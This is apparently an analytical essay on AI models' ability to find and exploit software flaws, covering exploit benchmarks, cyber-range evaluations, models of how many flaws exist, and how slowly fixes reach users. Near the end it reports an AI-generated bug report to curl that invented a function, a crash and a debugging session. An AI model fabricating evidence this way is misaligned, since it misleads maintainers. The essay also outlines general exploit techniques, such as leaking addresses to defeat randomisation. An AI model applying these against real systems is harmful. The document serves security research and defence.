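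The researchers then gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a privilege-escalation exploit for each, which would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The model referred to published exploit descriptions in a few cases, so recalling earlier work helped with some of the exploits. But it also built nearly a dozen Linux exploits that each combined two to four flaws it had found itself.

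Trying to write an exploit can also correct a mistaken view of how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview's exploit for the FreeBSD overflow described earlier gave full control of the server to anyone who could reach it over the internet. The flaw had looked harmless because FreeBSD uses canaries, but its compiler setting adds them only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise where its kernel sits in memory. A maintainer who relied on the source code alone might have given the repair a low priority.

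### The same flaws with protections on

Anthropic chose and ran those experiments itself. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, public test built from 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code that the system should forbid and use that code to fetch a secret value. AI judges check that the exploit uses the intended flaw, because older software often contains an easier one.

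The researchers first switched off the main protections, such as address randomisation, and then repeated each successful task with the protections on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, protections off | Of those, exploited again with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Standard protections stopped most of the exploits, including all of those by the weaker models. But Mythos Preview still succeeded with 17 of the 38 V8 flaws it had exploited without them, and GPT-5.5 with 8 of its 22 kernel flaws. The models could probably exploit more flaws than these counts show, since each had only one attempt per task. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

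The count also leaves out successes that would satisfy an attacker. Mythos Preview fetched the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but Mythos Preview used a different flaw in 69 of its tasks and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the models had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. Sometimes they abandoned the first as useless and searched the program for another.

Turning a crash into an exploit can take a lot of work, as one of GPT-5.4's successes shows. GPT-5.4 started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the ordinary version. It worked out the underlying mistake, found another way to trigger it that affected the ordinary version, and built up from reading a little memory to running a program of its choice. It failed when Wang and colleagues turned the protections back on.

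*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept the protections on throughout. It tested models on 41 known V8 flaws, giving them the fix for each but no input that triggered the flaw. A program checks for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary instructions, and records where a model gets stuck. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 steps per attempt.

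GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws and gained some control over memory inside V8's own sandbox with 13. It escaped the sandbox with two and ran arbitrary instructions with none, although it did so once when using OpenAI's own coding tool. None of the seven other public models ran arbitrary instructions. Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws, escaped the sandbox with 21 and ran arbitrary instructions with 18. The public models mostly stopped at the sandbox, while Mythos Preview nearly always completed the attack after escaping it.

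Even those 18 exploits would not take over a computer. Cheng and colleagues compare control of V8 to control of a single browser tab, and an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview contributed to a complete chain, from a web page to the core of the operating system, but the researchers worked with it on the later stages.

Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, and in ExploitGym it gave Mythos Preview some extra instructions. A program did the scoring for Lee and Brumley, who also checked Anthropic's transcripts, so their results are more reliable in this respect.

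Newer models have improved on the public models used in these tests. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and devices, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 security objectives, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that let it run commands on the server. It also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, though again with the sandbox off.

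### Where the models failed

Mythos Preview's most informative failure was in attacking Linux remotely. Over several thousand scans, it found many kernel flaws that let an attacker write to memory outside the intended bounds, and many of them could be triggered remotely. It could not turn any of these into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layers of protection. All of its working Linux exploits required the attacker to be running a program on the machine already. The difference between remote and local exploits matters a great deal for a server that lets strangers connect but not log in.

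Mythos Preview also failed to exploit a flaw it found in the software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer. The flaw let it write to the host's memory, which is normally a serious problem for a cloud company, but the most it could do with this was possibly cause a crash.

GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular expected to be hardest, and it did not succeed against any fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to write working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help. Irregular's results suggest that Astra had not reached it, at least on the targets Irregular chose.

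### Attacks on whole networks

After breaking into one program, an intruder in a company's network often still has to find passwords, move from one computer to the next and reach the system they are after. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether AI can do this.

AISI's test range *The Last Ones* simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model never finished a second range, *Cooling Tower*, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers. AISI gave the model network access at the start, had no defenders watching, and did not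 penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and could not say whether well-defended ones would stop it.

That conclusion soon needed revising. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10. These networks were still undefended. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, *Zero Energy*, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

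This is strong evidence against treating the April limits as lasting, but it doesn't contradict Irregular's finding about hardened targets. A network can have good security controls and still contain a badly configured account or an overlooked connection, and an intruder who finds one may not need to break any hardened program. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

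### From a published fix to an exploit

Attackers can learn from a published fix what was wrong with the old version, as they could from the one-line fix to the greeting function. Developers often also add a test to make sure that the flaw never returns, and the test may contain the input that triggers it. Wang and colleagues obtained many of their V8 inputs this way, because Google keeps the original crash reports private but publishes the tests with the fixes.

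In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 Linux kernel flaws that people had exploited for a Google bounty programme. For each flaw, an agent received only the fix and a copy of the kernel from just before it, with no internet access, and had to write a program that triggered the flaw. An agent using the older model GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the flaws in a single run and 64 over repeated runs. The average attempt, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost $4, so each flaw it triggered cost about $7.

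Triggering a flaw here meant crashing the kernel, which is an early step towards an exploit. The remaining steps cost more. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took less than a day and less than $2,000 to write one of its most complicated Linux exploits, which combined several known flaws. They chose that example to show the model's abilities, so it is not an average. Lee and Brumley's figures imply a broader estimate of roughly $1,400 per exploit. Mythos Preview made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, at about $204 per attempt, and produced 18 exploits. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

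These times are short compared with how long a fix takes to reach users. Linux has many versions, and each distributor has to adapt the fix to its own. Pu and colleagues say this often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year because someone overlooked the fix. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could therefore have an exploit weeks before many users can install the update. Human specialists could sometimes do this too, but they had to choose which flaws were worth the effort.

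### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken protections most when they make an attack tedious but not impossible. Such protections may force the attacker to try many memory layouts, for example, or to assemble an exploit from hundreds of small pieces. An AI keeps going where a person may give up, as it does with obfuscated programs. The researchers think what they call hard barriers, such as address randomisation and the ban on memory that is both writable and executable, will remain important.

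The reasoning is sound, but the two kinds are harder to separate than it suggests. Suppose randomisation leaves 4,096 possible positions and a program restarts after every wrong guess. At one guess a second, an attacker will find the right position within about 70 minutes. With 4.3 billion positions, the search could take 136 years. If the program never restarts, even 4,096 positions may be enough to stop the attack. The same protection can slow an attack or stop it, depending on how many positions there are and whether the attacker can guess again. Wang and colleagues saw agents defeat randomisation partly by guessing the few unknown digits of an address.

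Attackers can also go around a barrier. Part of the FreeBSD attack required a number with about four billion possible values. Mythos Preview found that the server gave any caller enough information to narrow it down to a few guesses. In Linux, the model repeatedly used a second flaw to learn the addresses that randomisation was meant to hide. Getting around a hard barrier takes another flaw or leak, so the barrier protects less where these are common.

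The tests support the claim in part. Protections stopped about 70% of the exploits that Mythos Preview had written without them, and Linux's defences kept it out completely when it attacked remotely. But Wang and colleagues turned on several protections at once in each repeated test, so we can't tell from their totals whether the tedious ones failed more often than the hard ones. V8's sandbox is a reason for caution, because it stopped nearly every public model in May, but Mythos Preview got through it for about half the flaws.

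### Skill or patience

Much of what looks superhuman in these results is speed. Professional testers told Anthropic that they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in hours, which implies that the testers could have written them. People had already exploited the flaws that Pu and colleagues got from the bounty programmes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques in the published exploits are well known.

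AISI has made the most direct comparison with people. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of self-contained tasks, and has timed experts on over a third of them. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which AISI estimates would each take an expert between eight and twelve hours. This suggests that the model can do a day of a specialist's work on such problems. The set has no tasks longer than these, so it can't show whether the model could also do work that takes a specialist a month.

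However, giving a model more time or running more copies of it apparently helps only if the model already has a certain level of skill. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end. The weaker models in Lee and Brumley's test often got stuck with many of their 300 steps left. For models with enough skill, more time and more copies can help a great deal, though thousands of scans did not produce a remote Linux exploit.

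The best candidate for something beyond a human expert is an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a V8 flaw from 2023. It worked almost every time, whereas earlier public exploits worked only some of the time, a serious drawback for an attacker who may get just one chance. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee said the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" without any public description to follow. The two human experts had already thought of the idea but lacked a reason to believe that so much difficult work would be worthwhile. Such a reason matters much less when a model can attempt the work for a few hundred dollars.

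## How many flaws there are and whether they can run out

An attacker has to find a flaw before writing an exploit for it. If defenders could find and fix nearly all the flaws in a program first, as Mozilla hopes to do with Firefox, AI's skill at writing exploits would matter much less. Whether they can depends on how many flaws there are, and security specialists disagreed about this long before AI could find any.

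### Sparse or dense

Schneier set out the question in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), an essay about whether the US government should report the flaws its agencies discover or keep them for spying. If flaws are sparse, each repair improves security, because it may remove a flaw that criminals or another government already know about. If flaws are plentiful, the Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different ones, so the Chinese can still use most of theirs after the Americans' are fixed.

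The security specialist Dan Geer addressed the question later that year in a talk at the Black Hat conference, which Kill Screen published. He argued that fixing one flaw out of six makes a real difference, while fixing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market, at ten times any rival's bid, and publish them all. This could work only if the supply was limited, and he believed it was. He also observed that people had once hunted flaws as a hobby, but that the work had become too hard to do in spare time. This suggests that easy flaws in the main products were already becoming rare.

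Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so two people would often find the same one. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Nobody noticed it for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offered a third answer. Flaws are sparse in any one program, so persistent searching can secure OpenSSL or Chrome. But the world contains an enormous amount of code, and rapid changes to it keep adding new flaws.

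At the other extreme, Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that any modern software has an essentially unlimited supply of flaws. He relies mainly on Rice's theorem, which does not support so strong a conclusion, because a program can have only three flaws even if nobody can prove there isn't a fourth.

Spring also argues, more convincingly, that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. A server that looks up internet addresses for anyone is working correctly if its owner offers a public service, but it is vulnerable if it should serve only one office. The number of flaws in a program can therefore change even if nobody edits the code. Spring recommends putting more effort into fast patching and systems that can survive a break-in, and less into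 trying to find the last flaw.

### The first attempts to measure the supply

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) tested whether flaws were running out, using 1,391 flaws from ICAT, the database that later became the NVD. If a release of a program were running out of flaws, people should have found fewer in it as it got older. Rescorla saw no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline.

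The data were too poor to rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would imply an effectively infinite supply of flaws. But when Rescorla fitted a declining curve to all the data at once, ignoring a known bias towards decline, it implied a total of only 1,521 flaws, most of them already found. If that curve were right, half of any group of flaws would be found in about three years.

Rescorla questioned whether it was worth finding and reporting flaws, because attackers can learn from a published fix about a flaw they might never have discovered. Let *A* be the harm from attacks after publication, while many people have yet to install the fix. Let *B* be the extra harm if criminals find the flaw first and exploit it in secret. If the finder says nothing, the expected harm is *p*(*A* + *B*), where *p* is the chance that criminals find the same flaw. Reporting it reduces the expected harm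 only if *p*(*A* + *B*) is greater than *A*. If *A* and *B* are equal, *p* has to be more than one half, but Rescorla thought it was much smaller.

AI weakens this argument by raising *p*. If a cheap public model can find a flaw in a few runs, criminals will probably soon find it too. As *p* approaches 1, reporting becomes the better choice under the formula for any positive *A* and *B*.

*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, answered Rescorla in 2006 with better data. ICAT often omitted the older versions that contained a flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's complete code history to trace each flaw to the release that introduced it. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been in the system at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.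 The decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the reported old flaws. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which implies that about 42 remained.

A 2004 rule of thumb from the technology blog Freedom to Tinker gives a very different number. It assumes one serious flaw per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, which would mean more than 3,000 serious flaws in the roughly 10 million lines OpenBSD had at the start of the study. OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, but that alone may not explain such a large gap. The model was based only on reported flaws, while the rule was one expert's guess about all flaws.

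The TCP flaw that Mythos Preview later found in OpenBSD dates from 1998, so it was present for most of the study but never appeared in the counts. This suggests that the study's model missed something, because the rate of reports can fall when people run out of flaws they know how to find, even if harder ones remain.

Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. If the number of searchers doubles while the number of flaws halves, the rate of discovery may stay the same. If people lose interest in an old program, the rate falls even though all its flaws are still there. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged this problem but had no data to correct for it.

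Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, known flaws per line generally fell from one release to the next. New code was not reliably better than old code, so the fall did not come from developers learning to write safer code. Recent releases also look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws.

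### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla assumes that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. If so, two people would rarely find the same flaw when there are thousands. A critic on a mailing list replied that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. In a message with the same title as his paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) accepted that this was an open question.

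Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, measured how often people independently found the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins, which name the people who report each flaw. Of 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. The true figure was probably higher, because Ozment could count a second finder only if that person reported the flaw before Microsoft released a patch, which usually took less than three months.

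Herr, Schneier and Morris collected more than 2,600 flaws for *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) and concluded that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier studies. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), on Schneier on Security, summarises a revised version. Other people rediscovered 12.57% of the Chrome flaws within 60 days. The yearly rediscovery rate across all the flaws generally rose over eight years and reached 19.6% in 2016. The researchers combined these rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year.

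The market for exploits provides less direct evidence. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes the research organisation RAND's study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. RAND concluded that a serious attacker can always get an affordable exploit for an unknown flaw in almost any target, and that the price reflects short supply and the exploit's value to the buyer more than the labour of making it. Unknown flaws were therefore available for nearly everything, but apparently not so abundant that sellers had to compete on price.

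How often people rediscover the same flaw depends on how many flaws there are and how thoroughly people search, and AI greatly changes how thoroughly they can search. A low rate of rediscovery therefore does not by itself show that flaws are plentiful. Two people who each read a tenth of a program will seldom find the same flaw, even if the program has only 20.

### A simple model of attack and defence

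Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. Assume for now that defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use a flaw only if they find it and defenders do not. The probability of this is *x*(1 − *x*), so attackers have *Nx*(1 − *x*) usable flaws on average.

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them, attackers have 9 usable flaws when *x* is 0.1. If better tools raise *x* to 0.5 for both sides, attackers have 25, which is the peak. If *x* rises to 0.9, they are back to 9. Better tools help attackers at first because defenders still miss most of what attackers find. As the tools improve further, attackers mostly find flaws that defenders have already fixed.

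Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They studied growing investment by each side rather than more skilled tools, and found that it can also favour attackers first and defenders later. If this pattern holds, people who expect attackers to gain and people who expect defenders to gain could be describing different stages of it.

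Attackers and defenders may not be equally good at finding flaws. If attackers find half of the 100 flaws and defenders find 90%, attackers are left with 5. If attackers find 90% and defenders find half, attackers are left with 45.

The number of usable flaws can also be a misleading measure of danger. When a single flaw is enough for an attack, the danger depends on whether attackers have any at all. With 100 flaws, attackers almost certainly have at least one if *x* is 0.9. The chance is 63% if *x* is 0.99 and about 10% if *x* is 0.999. This is one reason for protections such as Firefox's sandbox, which force an attacker to have several suitable flaws at once.

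### Adding repair

In practice defenders don't fix everything they find, and users don't install every fix. Let *r* be the share of the flaws found by defenders that get fixed on a user's machine. Defenders then remove any given flaw from that machine with probability *rx*, which leaves attackers with *Nx*(1 − *rx*) usable flaws. The table gives the results for *N* = 100.

| Share of found flaws fixed and installed | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% | Each side finds all |
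|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 30% | 9.7 | 42.5 | 65.7 | 70 |

The formula peaks at *x* = 1/(2*r*), which is below 1 only if *r* is greater than one half. If half or fewer of the fixes reach users, every improvement in searching leaves attackers with more usable flaws until both sides find everything.

Users may end up worse off than they started even when *r* is well above one half. If 80% of found flaws are fixed and the fixes installed, attackers have 20 usable flaws when both sides find everything, compared with 9.2 when each side finds only a tenth. If searching improves from an initial level *x*<sub>0</sub> until both sides find everything, attackers end with fewer usable flaws than they started with only if *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *x*<sub>0</sub>). When each side starts by finding a tenth of the flaws,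 this means that fixes for more than about 91% of found flaws have to reach users.

That may be realistic for a browser that updates itself, but *r* is zero for a camera that never receives updates, so better searching for its flaws can only help attackers. The open-source projects that Anthropic has searched were far below 91% in May 2026. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and counted 75 patches, though many of those reports were recent.

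The model leaves out timing. It compares what each side has found by the end, but a real attacker may use a flaw for months before a defender finds it. The model also treats all flaws as equally useful, though the difficulty of writing remote exploits for Linux shows that some are more useful than others.

### When both sides find the same flaws

Attackers and defenders probably don't find flaws independently, and this usually helps defenders. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard, and each side has a 0.9 probability of finding any given easy flaw and a 0.1 probability of finding any given hard one. Each side still finds half the flaws on average. But attackers now have only 9 usable flaws instead of 25, because defenders have fixed most of the easy ones and attackers have missed most of the hard ones. In general, the number falls by *N* times the variance of the probabilities,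 a measure of how much they differ between flaws. Here the variance is 0.16, so the number falls by 100 × 0.16 = 16.

According to Ozment, people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and concentrate on the same critical parts of a program. When someone describes a new type of mistake, many people also start looking for examples of it. AI could increase this overlap, since only a few companies make the best models and many people use each one. If attackers and defenders both ran the same model often enough, they would find nearly the same flaws, and the outcome would depend mostly on who searched first and how quickly the fixes reached users.

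Attackers can try to avoid finding the same flaws as a program's maintainers by choosing a model the maintainers have not used, since different models find partly different flaws. They might also search old and obscure parts of the program that the maintainers gave low priority. If this works, the two sides' lists overlap less than they would by chance, and the attackers keep more of their flaws than the simple formula predicts.

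### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 50, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If its 50 flaws are also a quarter of all the flaws, the program has 200. The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 120 remain.

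This method underestimates the total if some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, a program might have 50 easy flaws, each of which a team finds with probability 0.8, and 950 hard ones, each with probability 0.01. Two teams can expect to find about 50 flaws each, with about 32 in common. The method then estimates a total of 76 instead of 1,000. Two teams that keep finding the same flaws may have found nearly all of them, or they may both be unable to find the rest.

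The same reasoning can show how complete one search was. According to what appears to be OpenAI's account, quoted in a Hacker News comment, its Codex Security tool searched the network program dnsmasq and independently identified the faulty code behind four of six flaws that the maintainers later fixed. If those six were typical, the tool finds about two thirds of dnsmasq's flaws. But six is a tiny sample, and flaws that someone else has already found are probably easier to find than average.

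Anthropic's searches have also produced duplicates. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity describes how Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. About five months into Project Glasswing, Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. If these all belong to the 202 findings then marked as fixed, they make up about 9%, close to what Ozment found at Microsoft two decades earlier.

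The resemblance may be a coincidence. Some of the 18 patches could have removed a flaw by accident, as part of a larger change. Only two findings in the ledger are marked as duplicates, but this is weak evidence that duplicates are rare, because Anthropic checks for existing fixes before it reports a flaw. The ledger can't show how many of the same flaws criminals have found and kept to themselves.

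The longer a flaw goes unreported, the more likely someone else is to find it too. By June, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 of the 23,019 suspected flaws it had found. Garrity calculated that reporting the rest at that pace would take about 2.4 years, and he expected other people with AI tools to find many of them first. Some of those people could be attackers.

### New flaws

Developers add new flaws to a program for as long as they work on it, so there is no fixed stock to use up. Suppose they add 20 flaws a month, while searchers find and remove 5% of those present. The total settles at 400, because 5% of 400 is 20, the same number that developers add. If AI helps the searchers remove 25% a month, the total settles at 80.

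Most of the improvement comes quickly. In the first month after the change, the searchers remove 100 flaws instead of 20. After a year, about 90 flaws remain and the searchers are removing only slightly more than 20 a month, about as many as before they had AI, even though the program has less than a quarter as many flaws. A large rise in discoveries followed by a return to the old rate would therefore be a sign of success rather than a sign that the new tool had stopped working.

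The result depends just as much on how many flaws developers add. If AI leads them to write five times as much code of the same quality, they add 100 flaws a month, and the number settles at 400 again despite the better searching. If they use AI to catch three quarters of the original 20 flaws a month before release, only 5 get through, and the number settles at 20. Geer noticed in 2014 that machines were already writing some very large web applications and introducing flaws in them. He thought this might change his view of the supply of flaws, but could not tell in which direction.

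### What the AI searches show so far

Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* takes the thousands of flaws that AI has found in heavily audited programs as confirmation that flaws are dense. The numbers only partly support this. Anthropic's 23,019 suspected flaws in May came from more than 1,000 projects, so the average was at most 23 per project, including any false alarms. That is much closer to Geer's example of six flaws than to his example of six thousand, and fixing one of 23 removes about 4%. But 23 is only what one model had found by then, and the number varies widely between projects. The figures fit Errata Security's view at least as well, since modest numbers of flaws in many programs add up to an enormous total.

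Firefox provides the best comparison of two models on one program. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes went into Firefox 148. Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found while testing Mythos Preview.

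Nearly all of the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found must have been in Firefox when Opus 4.6 searched it, unless developers suddenly became far more careless in the weeks between the two versions. In the data from Shi, Zou and colleagues, half of Firefox's flaws had been in released versions for more than 308 days before Mozilla fixed them, and people found about 15 flaws a month on average. If the two counts use similar definitions, the 271 equal about 18 months of discoveries at that rate.

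One explanation for the twelvefold increase is that Mythos Preview found harder flaws that Opus 4.6 could not have found however long it searched. Another is that Opus 4.6 had found only a small share of the flaws it could find. It reported its first flaw after 20 minutes, and while the researchers were checking that one it produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. It examined nearly 6,000 files, but its search lasted only two weeks. Mozilla's later search may have covered more of the browser or run for longer, so some of the increase could come from more searching instead of a more capable model.

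Both explanations may be partly right. According to Mozilla, human experts could have found the 271 flaws, but there were far more than the available experts had time to look for. Until the new models arrived, the main limit on finding flaws in Firefox seems to have been experts' time, not the number of flaws.

Curl offers some evidence that the supply of flaws can shrink. After other AI tools had led to hundreds of fixes in curl, Mythos, a stronger model, found only one vulnerability. It should have found many more if curl had an endless supply of flaws about as hard to find as those already fixed. But a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, so the supply had not run out.

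Anthropic's running total is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate new projects from repeated searches of old ones. It rose from 23,019 suspected flaws in late May to 26,153 about three months later, then to 37,966 by early November. The slow growth over the summer could mean that Mythos Preview was running out of flaws to find in the projects it had searched, and the later jump could mean that newer models found flaws it had missed. Equally, Anthropic could have searched little in the summer and added many new projects in the autumn.

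AI searches allow a better test, because whoever pays for a search knows how much effort went into it, which Ozment and Schechter did not. Mozilla could give the same model the same budget for every new version of Firefox and count only the flaws in old code. A steady fall in that count would show that the model was running out of flaws it could find. If a stronger model then found hundreds more in the same code, that would show that many flaws had been beyond the first model's reach.

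The answer affects how long the transition lasts, because each new layer would increase *N*, the number of flaws that someone can find, and at first most of the new flaws would be unknown to both sides.

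## Whether repair can keep pace with discovery

How much AI helps defenders depends on what share of fixes reaches users' machines. In one case of the simple model of attack and defence, better searching by both sides made users safer only if that share exceeded about 91%. Finding flaws now takes little effort with AI, but people still do most of the work that follows.

### From a candidate to a protected user

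Suppose an AI agent finds an overflow in a small open-source library that reads image files. A photo editor includes the library, and people get the editor from a Linux distributor, which packages thousands of programs and keeps them updated. Six things have to happen before a user of the editor is safe.

| Step | Who does it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The finder or a security firm | Someone has to reproduce each finding and judge how serious it is |
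| Private report | The finder | Busy maintainers can take only so many reports at once |
| Fix | The library's maintainers, often volunteers | They have to understand the cause and avoid breaking other programs |
| Release | The same maintainers | They may support several versions, and each needs the fix |
| Adoption | The distributor and the makers of the editor | They have to adapt the fix, test it and wait for their next release |
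| Installation | The user or an employer's IT staff | They may fear a faulty update, or not know that one exists |

Small losses at each step add up. If every step succeeded for 95% of findings, only about 74% would end in an installed fix. Raising that share to 91% would require each step to succeed more than 98% of the time.

### What Anthropic's counts show

Anthropic publishes counts for the early steps. On 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities from its searches of open-source software. It had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those findings. In May, it had listed 23,019 candidates, about 1,600 reports and 75 patches for serious flaws.

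The share of candidates that reached a maintainer therefore rose from about 7% to 13%, but most were still waiting. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Maintainers had also received 3,225 unchecked reports, some at their own request. Anthropic calls human triage and review the bottleneck, and says it lacks the capacity to report many flaws that it or its partners have already confirmed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also considers how many reports a project's maintainers already have before it contacts them.

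By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or about 12%. That figure makes repair look slower than it is, because roughly half of the reports were at most ten weeks old. Garrity calculated in late August that 9.8% of the 26,153 findings at that time, or about 2,560, had reached a maintainer. Even if all 629 patches were for those older reports, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of them.

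The count also misses some repairs. Anthropic can count only the patches it knows about, and some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory. Anthropic also leaves out any patch that landed before it sent its report. Some real flaws may stay unpatched because maintainers choose not to fix them. A patch counts once it is released, even though many users may not have installed it.

These delays explain much of what Schneier found suspicious in June, when almost none of Anthropic's findings had a patch. But the gap between reports and patches still widened. Between late August and early November, the number of reports grew by about 2,500, while known patches grew by 208, from 421 to 629. Maintainers had responded in some way to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%.

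Garrity also complains that Anthropic's records are inconsistent. In August the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger of individual findings marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger contained 82 CVE records and 77 GitHub advisories, while separate lists had 70 and 49. Late updates may partly explain the differences, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in bulk. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals because many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings. The correction makes the November figures more reliable, but comparisons with August are only approximate.

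Companies that search their own code can fix vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Garrity's 202 fixed findings came from 113 projects over nearly five months, and even the dashboard's higher figure of 421 is less than twice Mozilla's. Mozilla doesn't need an outside firm to write reports or a distributor to adapt its fixes. It also employs people who know the code, and most copies of Firefox update automatically.

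### The maintainers' side

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an early AI-generated report to the curl project that was confident, polite and entirely false. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the AI had invented the crash and the debugging session presented as proof. Such reports became so common that curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026, because the payments encouraged people to submit whatever an AI produced.

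The reports then resumed, and by autumn Stenberg was receiving large numbers of well-written, technically correct reports and few worthless ones. Many described ordinary bugs that the sender had mistaken for vulnerabilities, and some were duplicates because several people had run the same tools.

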